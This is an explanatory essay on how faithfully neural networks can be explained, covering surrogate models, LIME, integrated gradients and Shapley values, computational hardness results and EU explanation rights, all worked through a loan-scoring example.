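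Local explanations have an easier task, because they only have to match the network near one input. The lender's network shows how much this can help. For everyone with at least one late payment who spends at least 30% of income on debt, its score is exactly

score = 6 − L − 0.1 × D

The formula covers the 24-year-old woman from earlier, whose score is 6 − 3 − 4 = −1. It has no hidden units and makes no errors within its region, but it can fail outside it. For an applicant with the same debt and no late payments, it gives a score of 2, while the network gives 1. Rao proves that a smooth function always has a very short local explanation if the region is small enough, because a single constant is enough. The theorem extends this to regions of any size, but the proof assumes that a program can return the right value for each part of a larger region without storing or computing those values.

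These theorems don't apply to the many useful explanations that aren't meant to reproduce the network's outputs. "Age has no effect on the score" is short and true for every applicant, but nobody could calculate a score from it. "With one late payment instead of three, you would have got the loan" is also short and true. An explanation is faithful in the ordinary sense if what it asserts is true, even if it is incomplete because it doesn't determine every output.

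### What the law asks for

Rao argues that some regulations implicitly require something mathematically impossible. The main result, a trilemma, is that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The proof assumes that any short explanation of a complex enough model has a large error. But the theorem it relies on guarantees an error only as large as the smallest possible difference between two outputs, however complex the model is. For a credit score with two decimals, that is an error of 0.01 for one applicant.

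Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, one of Rao's examples, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. "Enough" leaves room for approximation, and Rao says only that the requirement may be contradictory. A regulator would be asking for the impossible if it required a one-page rule that reproduces every output of every language model, but European law has no such requirement.

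Two other rules deal directly with people like the refused applicant. One comes from the Austrian mobile-phone case (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in February 2025. The court asked for an explanation of how the company had used the customer's data, not of every step of the procedure, so a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense might well fail its test. The other, Article 86 of the AI Act, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them and rest on the output of a high-risk system, such as a credit score. The organisation that made the decision must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

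Both rules require a partial account of one decision, and the theorems don't prevent anyone from giving one. A lender is more likely to break these rules by giving a false explanation. The rule about applicants under 30 is short and easy to understand, but it doesn't describe how the lender used anybody's data.

### The cost of finding an explanation

A short and correct explanation may exist and still take too long to find. Researchers have studied this mainly for two kinds of explanation, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats in a common framework. A sufficient reason is a set of input variables whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other variables are. A contrastive reason is a set of variables that someone could change to get a different decision. For the 24-year-old woman, the number of late payments is a sufficient reason by itself, because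 three late payments lead to a refusal at any debt and any age. It is also a contrastive reason, because she would have got the loan with one late payment instead of three. Her debt by itself is neither a sufficient nor a contrastive reason.

With three variables, anyone can find these sets by trial and error. With many variables, the difficulty depends on the type of model. Bassan and colleagues report these results by Pablo Barceló and colleagues from 2020:

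| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest contrastive reason | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes the task practical. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for NP-hard problems, though good software can often solve the cases people care about. A proposed contrastive reason, at least, is easy to check, because the lender only has to change the variables as suggested and run the network once.

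Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are thought to be harder still, because they involve a search within a search. Confirming that five of 30 yes-or-no variables are sufficient means showing that none of the about 34 million settings of the other 25 changes the decision. Checking all 142,506 sets of five by brute force would take almost 5 trillion runs of the network. Clever algorithms can skip most of these runs, but no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the number of steps for every network.

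The hardness result for decision trees matters little for the interpretability of small trees, because it describes how the work grows with the size of the tree. A tree with seven leaves tests at most six different variables, so there are at most 64 sets of variables to try. And the variables tested on the path to a decision always form a sufficient reason, though not always the smallest one.

A probabilistic sufficient reason has a weaker guarantee. It only has to preserve the decision with a probability of, say, 95% when the other variables vary. Even finding a set from which nothing more can be removed, rather than the smallest set, is NP-hard for decision trees, because fixing another variable can make the decision less certain. Suppose a network approves loans for 69% of all applicants, including one who has no late payments and spends 40% of his income on debt. Fixing debt at 40% can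 lower the share approved, since high debt counts against an applicant. A program that removes variables one at a time may therefore get stuck at a set from which it can't remove any single variable, even though it could remove two together.

Bassan and colleagues found that this problem disappears for global explanations. They averaged the probability over all applicants and proved that fixing another variable can never lower this average. So the simple procedure works. It starts with all the variables and keeps removing the one that matters least, as long as the average stays above the threshold. With 30 variables, it needs at most 465 comparisons. If the probabilities come from a fixed data set, the procedure takes polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The local version of the problem remains NP-hard for neural networks even with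 a fixed data set.

The gap between global and local explanations is wider for the smallest contrastive reason. If the variables are independent, a similar procedure finds a global set whose size exceeds the smallest possible by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of cases in the data. For a single decision, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest size unless P = NP.

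The global result is of limited use because a global sufficient reason lists the variables on which decisions mostly depend, but not how they depend on them. It can even be trivial. If every applicant in the data has a different income, recorded to the cent, then income alone identifies the applicant and therefore the decision, so it qualifies as a sufficient reason for the whole data set. The refused woman wants an explanation of her own case, which is still hard to find.

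Researchers face a similar search when they look inside a network for a circuit, a subset of its parts that carries out a particular behaviour. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed the computational complexity of this search in 2025, and Bassan and colleagues cite their work as evidence that explanations with guarantees tend to get harder to compute as models become more complex.

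A lender can still give a lawful explanation, because neither Article 86 nor the Court of Justice requires the smallest set of reasons. The lender can try a few realistic changes to an application, run the network on each, and report one that would have led to a loan. For a large network, it usually can't promise that no simpler change would have worked.

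## Fitting a simpler model to the network's outputs

The consultants who told the lender that its network refuses applicants under 30 had built a surrogate. To build one, you choose some inputs, run the network on them, record its outputs, and fit a simple model to those outputs. You then measure the simple model's fidelity on inputs that you didn't use for fitting. If f is the network and G is a family of simple models, such as decision trees, the fitting step looks for the g in G that minimises

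Σ π(z) × loss(f(z), g(z)) + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the chosen inputs z, π(z) is the weight given to each, and the loss measures how far g's output is from the network's. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree. The true outcomes don't appear in the formula, so a good surrogate copies the network's mistakes too.

How closely a simpler model matches the network depends on the inputs used to compare them. The rule about applicants under 30 agreed with the network on 95% of 1,000 past applicants. Suppose the consultants had shuffled the ages among those records and run the network again. Since the network ignores age, it would have refused about 31% of every age group, and the rule would have agreed with it on only about 58% of the shuffled records. But shuffling can produce records of impossible people, such as an 18-year-old who was late with loan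 payments at 16.

### Trees that copy a network

Computer scientists were extracting decision trees from networks by the 1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that generates extra inputs and uses the network to classify them. It draws the value of each variable separately, much like the shuffling above, and uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN can always generate more. It also grows the tree first where the estimated gain in fidelity is largest. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions, some of which had the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"

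They tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer, and compared its trees with those that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data:

| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
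| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were between 1.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but still more accurate than the trees learned from the data. They were less reliable as explanations than a reader would expect from the fidelity column. On the promoter task, the tree agreed with the true answers more often than with the network. Because there are only two possible answers, we can work out from the table that the tree copied only about 40% of the network's errors. For most of the network's mistakes, then, the tree gave the correct answer and so couldn't show why the network had gone wrong.

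Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained trees on a mixture of the true labels and a network's predictions. At each branching point, their tree multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a tree with eight levels of branching points reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when trained on the mixture. The network reached 99.21%. On a table of measurements of printed letters, training on the mixture raised a tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, far below the 95.9% of the group of networks that supplied the predictions.

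Frosst and Hinton report accuracy rather than fidelity, but the letter tree must have disagreed with the networks in at least 14.9% of cases, since their accuracies differ by that much. The digit tree isn't very simple either. A single decision involves eight questions, each with 784 weights, one for every pixel, although a picture of the weights can help. In a smaller tree, one question separates 3s from 8s based on whether there is ink in the two places where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open.

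This explains why the tree classifies an image as a 3, not why the network does. Frosst and Hinton write that their tree mimics the network's function but "works in a completely different way", so they propose using the tree instead of the network whenever someone needs an explanation. That proposal is consistent, since a user who can accept the tree's lower accuracy no longer needs an explanation of the network.

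### Formulas from inside a network

A surrogate can also copy a network's internal parts. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained networks to predict how simulated particles accelerate. One component of each network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for every pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another component computes the particle's acceleration from the sum. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages.

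After training, the team used symbolic regression, which searches combinations of operations such as +, × and log for a short formula that fits. Searching for each component's formula separately greatly reduces the work. If each of two components has a billion candidate formulas, a joint search covers 10^18 pairs, while two separate searches cover two billion formulas. The team then replaced the components with the formulas and adjusted the formulas' constants to fit the data.

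They recovered known force laws this way, but only from networks they had constrained to use compact messages. In a standard network with 100 numbers per message, the true forces accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the most variable message components. With a penalty on large messages, the forces accounted for at least 97% in simulations of springs and gravity-like forces, but less than 1% with electric charges. Limiting messages to two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the simulated space, gave at least 94% in every case. The penalised networks usually made the most accurate predictions.

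These percentages compare the messages with the forces, not the final formula with the network. The formula may well differ from the network, because the team readjusted its constants to the data. In a further experiment on simulated dark matter, the team found a new formula that predicted unfamiliar data better than the network did, so the two must have disagreed on those data. The better predictions are a success for someone studying dark matter, but the disagreement makes the formula a less faithful description of the network.

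Access to a network's internal values can also make decision trees easier to find. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns networks into such trees in polynomial time if the network's internal representation linearly encodes the necessary intermediate steps.

### Word-counting rules for a language model

Most language models are transformers, networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tries to match these predictions with rules based on counting. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule looks up which words followed that exact phrase in the training text. Another drops "tired" and looks up "the dog", and a third accepts any word in place of "tired". Nguyen used 378 such rules, which look at up to seven tokens.

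The best rule's top prediction matched the transformer's for 79% of tokens in held-out children's stories and 68% in Wikipedia articles. The two transformers had 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

However, Nguyen chose the best rule separately for each token, after seeing the transformer's prediction. This gives the rules a large advantage, because specifying one of 378 rules takes up to 8.6 bits, and specifying any token in the vocabulary takes only 15. A fairer surrogate is a single rule that always uses the longest stretch of recent text, up to seven tokens, that also occurs in the training data. This rule agreed with the transformers on 56.7% of tokens in the stories and 43.9% in Wikipedia.

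Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because an explanation would have to predict which rule applies and why. Nguyen made some progress towards that by training the story model five times on the same data, in a different order each time, and found that where the five versions made similar predictions, a counting rule usually came close to them. This helps to identify the predictions that follow some rule, but it doesn't identify the rule.

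### LIME

If no simple model fits the whole network, one may still fit near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain how a network classified a review, LIME makes thousands of copies of the review with random words deleted and runs the network on each. For a photograph, it greys out random patches. It then gives each altered copy z a weight that depends on its distance D from the original x:

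π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g by minimising

Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words or patches remain. The complexity penalty is infinite for any model that uses more than K words and zero otherwise. In practice, LIME first selects K words with a standard statistical method and then fits their coefficients. The coefficients are the explanation.

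The choice of σ can reverse an explanation. Suppose another lender's network scores people by their number of credit cards c, with the formula c − 8 × max(0, c − 4), and a woman with three cards asks how her cards affect her score. The same weighted fit works for a numerical variable. It uses these five points:

| Cards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
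| Weight if σ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Weight if σ = 3 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Because the weights are symmetric around three cards, the slope of the best line is

Σ weight × (c − 3) × score / Σ weight × (c − 3)²

This gives +0.67 for σ = 1 and −0.48 for σ = 3, with the sign changing at about σ = 1.47. Depending on σ, the woman will hear either that more cards would help her or that they would hurt her. In fact a fourth card would help and a fifth would get her refused, and no straight line can represent both effects. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the network is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

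This example uses every point in the neighbourhood, but LIME normally uses a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to the resulting noise, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on decision trees and logistic regressions that relied on at most ten words for any review. These models were simple enough that the researchers knew which words mattered, and LIME found over 90% of those words. This is encouraging, but a short linear explanation is much more likely to be faithful to such models than to a deep network.

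LIME also helped people spot a crude flaw. The team deliberately trained a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

### When a simplified model meets new inputs

A global surrogate also has a kind of neighbourhood, the range of inputs used to fit and test it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured what happens outside that range. They simplified one component of a trained transformer and left the rest intact. The result should match the original more easily than a new model fitted to the network's outputs would.

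The component was an attention head, which controls how much information each position in a text receives from earlier positions. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier position. The team used 1,000 training sequences to simplify these lists in two ways. One method kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most, and the other replaced each list with the nearest of a small number of typical lists. A third simplification needed no data and made the head take all its information from the position whose key best matched the query.

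The main task was to close brackets correctly, as in "([])", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The team trained small two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on 200,000 sequences. The transformers were perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing with different bracket types, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

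The team then simplified the head in the second layer. With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified transformer made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar patterns, but it often differed on new patterns, where the original still got almost everything right. A version with eight dimensions failed on some sequences at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. Anyone who relied on these versions would have underestimated the original. Another version, in which the head took everything from the best match, was faithful on new patterns but slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting, so relying on it there would have meant overestimating the original.

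The errors suggest that the simplified lists kept information about whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is always the same for a closing bracket and its partner, but lost some of the finer information about depth. The transformer could often do without that finer information on familiar patterns but needed it on new ones.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers, which they trained to predict the next character in Java programs. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower for JavaScript, PHP and Go, languages the transformers had never seen. The worst case was a head that helps repeat words from earlier in a program. With 16 of its 64 dimensions left, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61%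 for an unseen language.

Not all new inputs produced a clear gap. Java programs with deeper nesting did not, possibly because real programs contain other clues that help to predict brackets. On a third task, turning instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the gap was small for longer sequences and absent for new combinations with the verb "jump". The models were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

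High fidelity gives little protection when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the network on every input of one unusual kind, which makes up 1% of the data, and agrees on the rest. If that kind makes up half of next year's inputs, the surrogate will disagree with the network half the time. In general, if no kind of input becomes more than M times as common, the share of disagreements grows at most M-fold. There is no such M for inputs that never occurred in the original data, and the measured fidelity doesn't show how well the surrogate matches the network on them.

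Even a surrogate that agreed with the network on every input could misdescribe how the network works. In the transformers that Friedman and colleagues trained on brackets, the second head attends mostly to the latest unmatched opening bracket. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) predicts from theory that a transformer can also solve this task and generalize to new inputs while spreading its attention evenly. If so, a surrogate that finds the latest unmatched bracket would predict both transformers' outputs but describe the attention of only one.

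### Guarantees within a stated range

Rao proved that a copy simpler than the network's function must err somewhere, but defenders of surrogates can reply that a lender may only need one that works for ordinary applicants. This is reasonable if the lender specifies which applicants count as ordinary and tests the copy on a fresh random sample of them. If the copy agrees with the network on all 3,000 applicants in a sample, the lender can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 0.1% of that population. The lender can then use the copy to predict the network's decisions, but not to identify which variables the network used.

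Recent work tries to give similar guarantees for local explanations. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) explain the network's output for one person with a linear formula that uses at most k yes-or-no variables and must give exactly that output. In their example, a network sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. In the formula, her low debt contributes −3 percentage points and her short credit history contributes +11, which add up to 8. LIME doesn't require an exact match. With σ = 3, its line for the woman with three credit cards gives her a score of 1.74, although the network gives her 3.

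Koriche and colleagues distinguish two errors. The fidelity error is the average squared difference between formula and network over the applicant's neighbours, divided by four. The relevance error is closer to what she wants to know. For a yes-or-no decision, it covers only the neighbours who get the same result from the formula as she does, and it is the share of them who get a different decision from the network. Minimising the relevance error directly is intractable for neural networks, but they prove that

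relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

In their notation a larger σ means a narrower neighbourhood, the reverse of LIME's. Each variable of a neighbour matches the applicant's with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a neighbour matches her on all k variables, and therefore gets the same result from the formula, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. If the network decides differently for her and for a neighbour who shares her result, the formula is wrong about that neighbour. Averaging only over neighbours who share her result can therefore multiply the error by at most the factor in the inequality.

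For a formula with five variables and σ = 3, the factor is about 1.3, so a fidelity error of 2% guarantees a relevance error below 3%. For σ = 0, when every possible applicant counts equally as a neighbour, the factor is 32, so the same fidelity error only guarantees a relevance error of at most 64%. In tests against LIME, Koriche and colleagues' methods consistently had lower relevance errors, although LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error because its formula didn't have to match the network's output for the applicant.

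The stronger guarantee covers a very small neighbourhood. If the application form has 20 yes-or-no questions and σ is 3, the neighbours differ from the applicant in about one answer on average, and 38% of them have exactly the same answers as she does.

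## Scoring the inputs behind one prediction

A LIME explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. Other methods use the network's own function to assign each input variable an attribution score, which measures how much that variable contributed to one output.

The lender's network gives a score of −1 to the 24-year-old woman, who has three late payments and spends 40% of her income on debt. It gives a score of 2 to an applicant of the same age with no late payments and no debt. This second applicant is the baseline, the reference input that stands for the absence of information. The woman scores three points below the baseline. Late payments account for two of those points and debt for one, so her attribution scores are −2 for late payments, −1 for debt and 0 for age.

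Given that baseline, these scores are the only reasonable ones, because the network adds up a separate effect for each variable. When variables interact, there are several reasonable ways to divide the difference among them, and they can give different scores.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of the output f with respect to a variable xᵢ, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which f changes when xᵢ alone changes slightly. Software can compute the gradients for all the inputs in one backward pass through the network. For the refused woman, they are −1 per late payment, −0.1 per percentage point of debt, and 0 for age. All three are correct, but the first two are in different units. If the lender recorded debt as a fraction of income, the gradient for debt would be −10.

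A common remedy is to multiply each gradient by the value of its variable. This gives −3 for late payments and −4 for debt, which wrongly ranks debt as the bigger problem. The first 30% of income spent on debt has no effect on the prediction, and the gradient at 40% doesn't reflect that.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a starker example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it is the only variable. The researchers consider this a violation of sensitivity, a basic requirement that if the input and the baseline differ in a single variable and the outputs differ, that variable must get a non-zero score.

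Their own method, integrated gradients, looks at the whole route from the baseline to the input. It moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each variable has travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, x increases from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the entire change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

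### Shapley values

The other main method comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the input variables. Let v(S) be the network's output when we know only the variables in the set S. We reveal the variables one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes at each step, and average each variable's change over all possible orders. With n variables, the result for variable i is

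φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the variables in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several such methods together under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). An exact calculation is usually out of reach, because 30 variables already have more than a billion subsets. One of their approximations, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model in the same way as LIME but chooses the weights differently. If s of the M variables are present in an altered input, its weight is

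(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s variables out of M. With four variables, an input that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 0.25, and an input that keeps two gets 0.125. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values, whereas LIME's usual weights do not.

The formula doesn't define v(S). A network needs a value for every variable, so it can't run with some of them missing. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, replace the missing values with values from a baseline and call the result Baseline Shapley. Lundberg and Lee instead define v(S) as the average output over cases that share the known values.

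### Two functions with the same scores

Suppose one lender approves people who have both a steady job (x₁) and a guarantor (x₂), while another approves people who have at least one of the two. An applicant has both, so her input is (1,1), and the baseline is an applicant with neither, (0,0). Integrated gradients need smooth functions, so we write the first lender's rule (AND) as x₁x₂ and the second's (OR) as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

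For AND, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 along the straight line and averages ½. For OR, it is 1 − x₂, which falls from 1 to 0 and also averages ½. Shapley values also give each variable ½ for both functions. The variable added second gets all the credit for AND, the variable added first gets it all for OR, and each variable comes first in half of the orders.

| | AND | OR |
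|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Gradients at (1,1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Output if she loses her guarantor | 0 | 1 |
| Both methods, baseline (1,0) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The applicant would lose her loan from the first lender if her guarantor withdrew, but not from the second, yet the scores are the same for both. Plain gradients distinguish the two lenders, but they violate completeness because they add up to 2 for the first (AND) and 0 for the second (OR), while the output changed by 1 in both cases.

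Changing the baseline to (1,0), an applicant with a job and no guarantor, also gives AND and OR different scores. For AND, the job gets 0 and the guarantor gets 1. For OR, both get 0, because the baseline applicant is already approved. These scores are more informative because the baseline and the input differ only in the guarantor, so computing them amounts to removing the guarantor and running the function again.

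### What the axioms settle

Researchers defend these methods mainly by listing axioms, properties that any reasonable score should have, and proving that their method satisfies them. The most important ones are these:

| Axiom | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley | SHAP with averages over matching cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness: scores add up to the change in output | no | yes | yes | yes |
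| Dummy: a variable the network ignores gets zero | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Symmetry: interchangeable variables with equal values get equal scores | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores | yes | yes | yes | yes |

(Sundararajan and Najmi report that the last method violates linearity too, but their example compares functions of different variables. If all the functions have the same variables, averaging preserves sums.)

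More than one method satisfies these axioms, and the methods can give different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give x₁ the full credit of 1, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. Baseline Shapley gives each variable ½, because the output stays at zero until both have been raised. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with the same baseline, integrated gradients give 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, while baseline Shapley gives them 170 and 46.

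Singling out one method requires further axioms, which Sundararajan and Najmi identify for integrated gradients and baseline Shapley. Neither method's scores depend on the units of the variables. Integrated gradients also satisfy proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs. Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls when a variable rises, raising that variable never lowers its score. Under some technical conditions, each method is the only one that satisfies its full list of axioms. An applicant has no obvious reason to care about one list more than the other.

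Lundberg and Lee had claimed that SHAP is the only method with three properties. Local accuracy is their version of completeness, and missingness gives absent variables a score of zero. Consistency means that if the network changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before, whatever the values of the others, the variable's score does not fall. They argued that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample, which also works for AND. If we always reveal the job first and the guarantor second, the job gets 0 and the guarantor gets 1. This method has all three properties but not symmetry. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) repairs the theorem by adding a restricted form of symmetry.

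Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that Lundberg and Lee designed for deep networks, violates it because it works through the network layer by layer. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, and the baseline is zero. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, Deep SHAP gives them ¼ each and gives x₃ ½. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets ½. The Shapley values of the whole function are ⅓ each.

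Implementation invariance is a sensible requirement for someone who wants to know what the output depends on. But it means the scores can't show how the network computes its output, since two networks that work in entirely different ways get identical scores if they always give the same output for the same input.

### The choice of baseline

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline and recommend checking that the network's output for it is close to zero. With this baseline, the formula for integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, because it multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′. A panda's black ears would score zero even if the network relied on them to recognise the animal.

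With loans, we can answer different questions by choosing different baselines. If we compare the refused woman with a man who also has three late payments but spends only 20% of his income on debt, her late payments get 0 and her debt gets −1. Reducing her debt to 20% would raise her score only to 0, and the lender would still refuse her, even though she might conclude from this comparison that she should pay off debt. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the choice of baseline useful because we can pick one that shares the applicant's unchangeable characteristics, so that all the blame falls on things she can change. They accept that having this choice also makes the scores harder to interpret.

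A baseline can also represent a specific alternative. *GANMEX* (2020) uses an image-generating network to produce baselines for explaining why a model assigns an image to one class rather than another. When no baseline is an obvious choice, one can average the scores over many baselines drawn from the data.

SHAP's averages over matching cases make the scores depend on correlations in the data, even though they seem to avoid the choice. Suppose half of the lender's applicants are under 30 with three late payments, the other half are older with none, and everyone spends 40% of income on debt. The network scores the younger applicants −1 and the older ones 1, so the average is 0. If we learn about a younger applicant's late payments first, her expected score drops from 0 to −1, and learning her age changes nothing. If we learn her age first, the expected score also drops to −1, because every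 applicant under 30 has three late payments. Averaging over the two orders gives age and late payments −½ each, although the network does not use age. The lender's consultants made the same mistake when they concluded that the network refuses applicants under 30.

Sundararajan and Najmi found this problem in practice. They trained a linear model on data from 442 patients to predict the progress of diabetes, and the model used only three of the ten variables. SHAP with averages over matching cases gave non-zero scores to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten variables got identical scores. The noise made every value unique, so any single variable was enough to identify the patient and determine the prediction, and the first variable in each order got all the credit. Treating similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on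 how similar the values must be.

If we draw the missing values independently of the known ones, age gets its correct score of zero. But the network then has to process unrealistic inputs, such as a photograph with half its pixels blacked out, and its outputs may be erratic because training never covered anything similar. Integrated gradients work better for images in this respect, because the line from a black image to a photograph passes only through darker versions of the photograph. For a table of applicants, though, the line can pass through impossible values, such as 1.3 late payments.

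### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, extends the problem with AND and OR to every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. It shows that when the class of models is moderately rich, as neural networks easily are, the scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves.

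The reason is easiest to see with one variable. The lender described earlier uses a network that scores people by their number of credit cards c, with the formula c − 8 × max(0, c − 4). A rival lender's network uses 2c − 4 × max(0, c − 2.25). Both networks give 0 to someone without cards and 3 to a woman with three. With a baseline of zero cards, every method that satisfies completeness must therefore give her cards a score of 3 in both networks. But a fourth card would raise her score to 4 with the first lender and lower it to 1 with the second.

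Suppose someone invents a rule that looks at the attribution scores and answers whether a fourth card would help. The rule may involve chance. Since the scores are the same for both networks, it answers "yes" with the same probability p in both cases. It is right with probability p about the first network and 1 − p about the second. Let a be the rule's lowest chance of being right among all networks for which the correct answer is yes, and b its lowest chance among those for which it is no. Then

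a + b ≤ p + (1 − p) = 1

and tossing a coin also achieves a + b = 1.

Some networks with many variables add up a separate function of each one, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. For these networks, integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley both give xᵢ a score of fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(xᵢ′). The score depends on fᵢ only at xᵢ and xᵢ′, so fᵢ can still rise or fall around xᵢ without changing it. Averaging over many baselines doesn't fix this. It replaces fᵢ(xᵢ′) with an average, and suitable values of fᵢ far from xᵢ can keep that average the same.

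This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead people about most networks that engineers train. It also doesn't apply to narrow classes of models. In a linear model with coefficients bᵢ, the score is bᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), so anyone who knows the input xᵢ and the baseline xᵢ′ can work out bᵢ as long as the two differ. The result doesn't apply to gradients either, which aren't complete. Gradients correctly give the effect of a very small change, but they can't show the first lender's customer that a fifth card would be a disaster.

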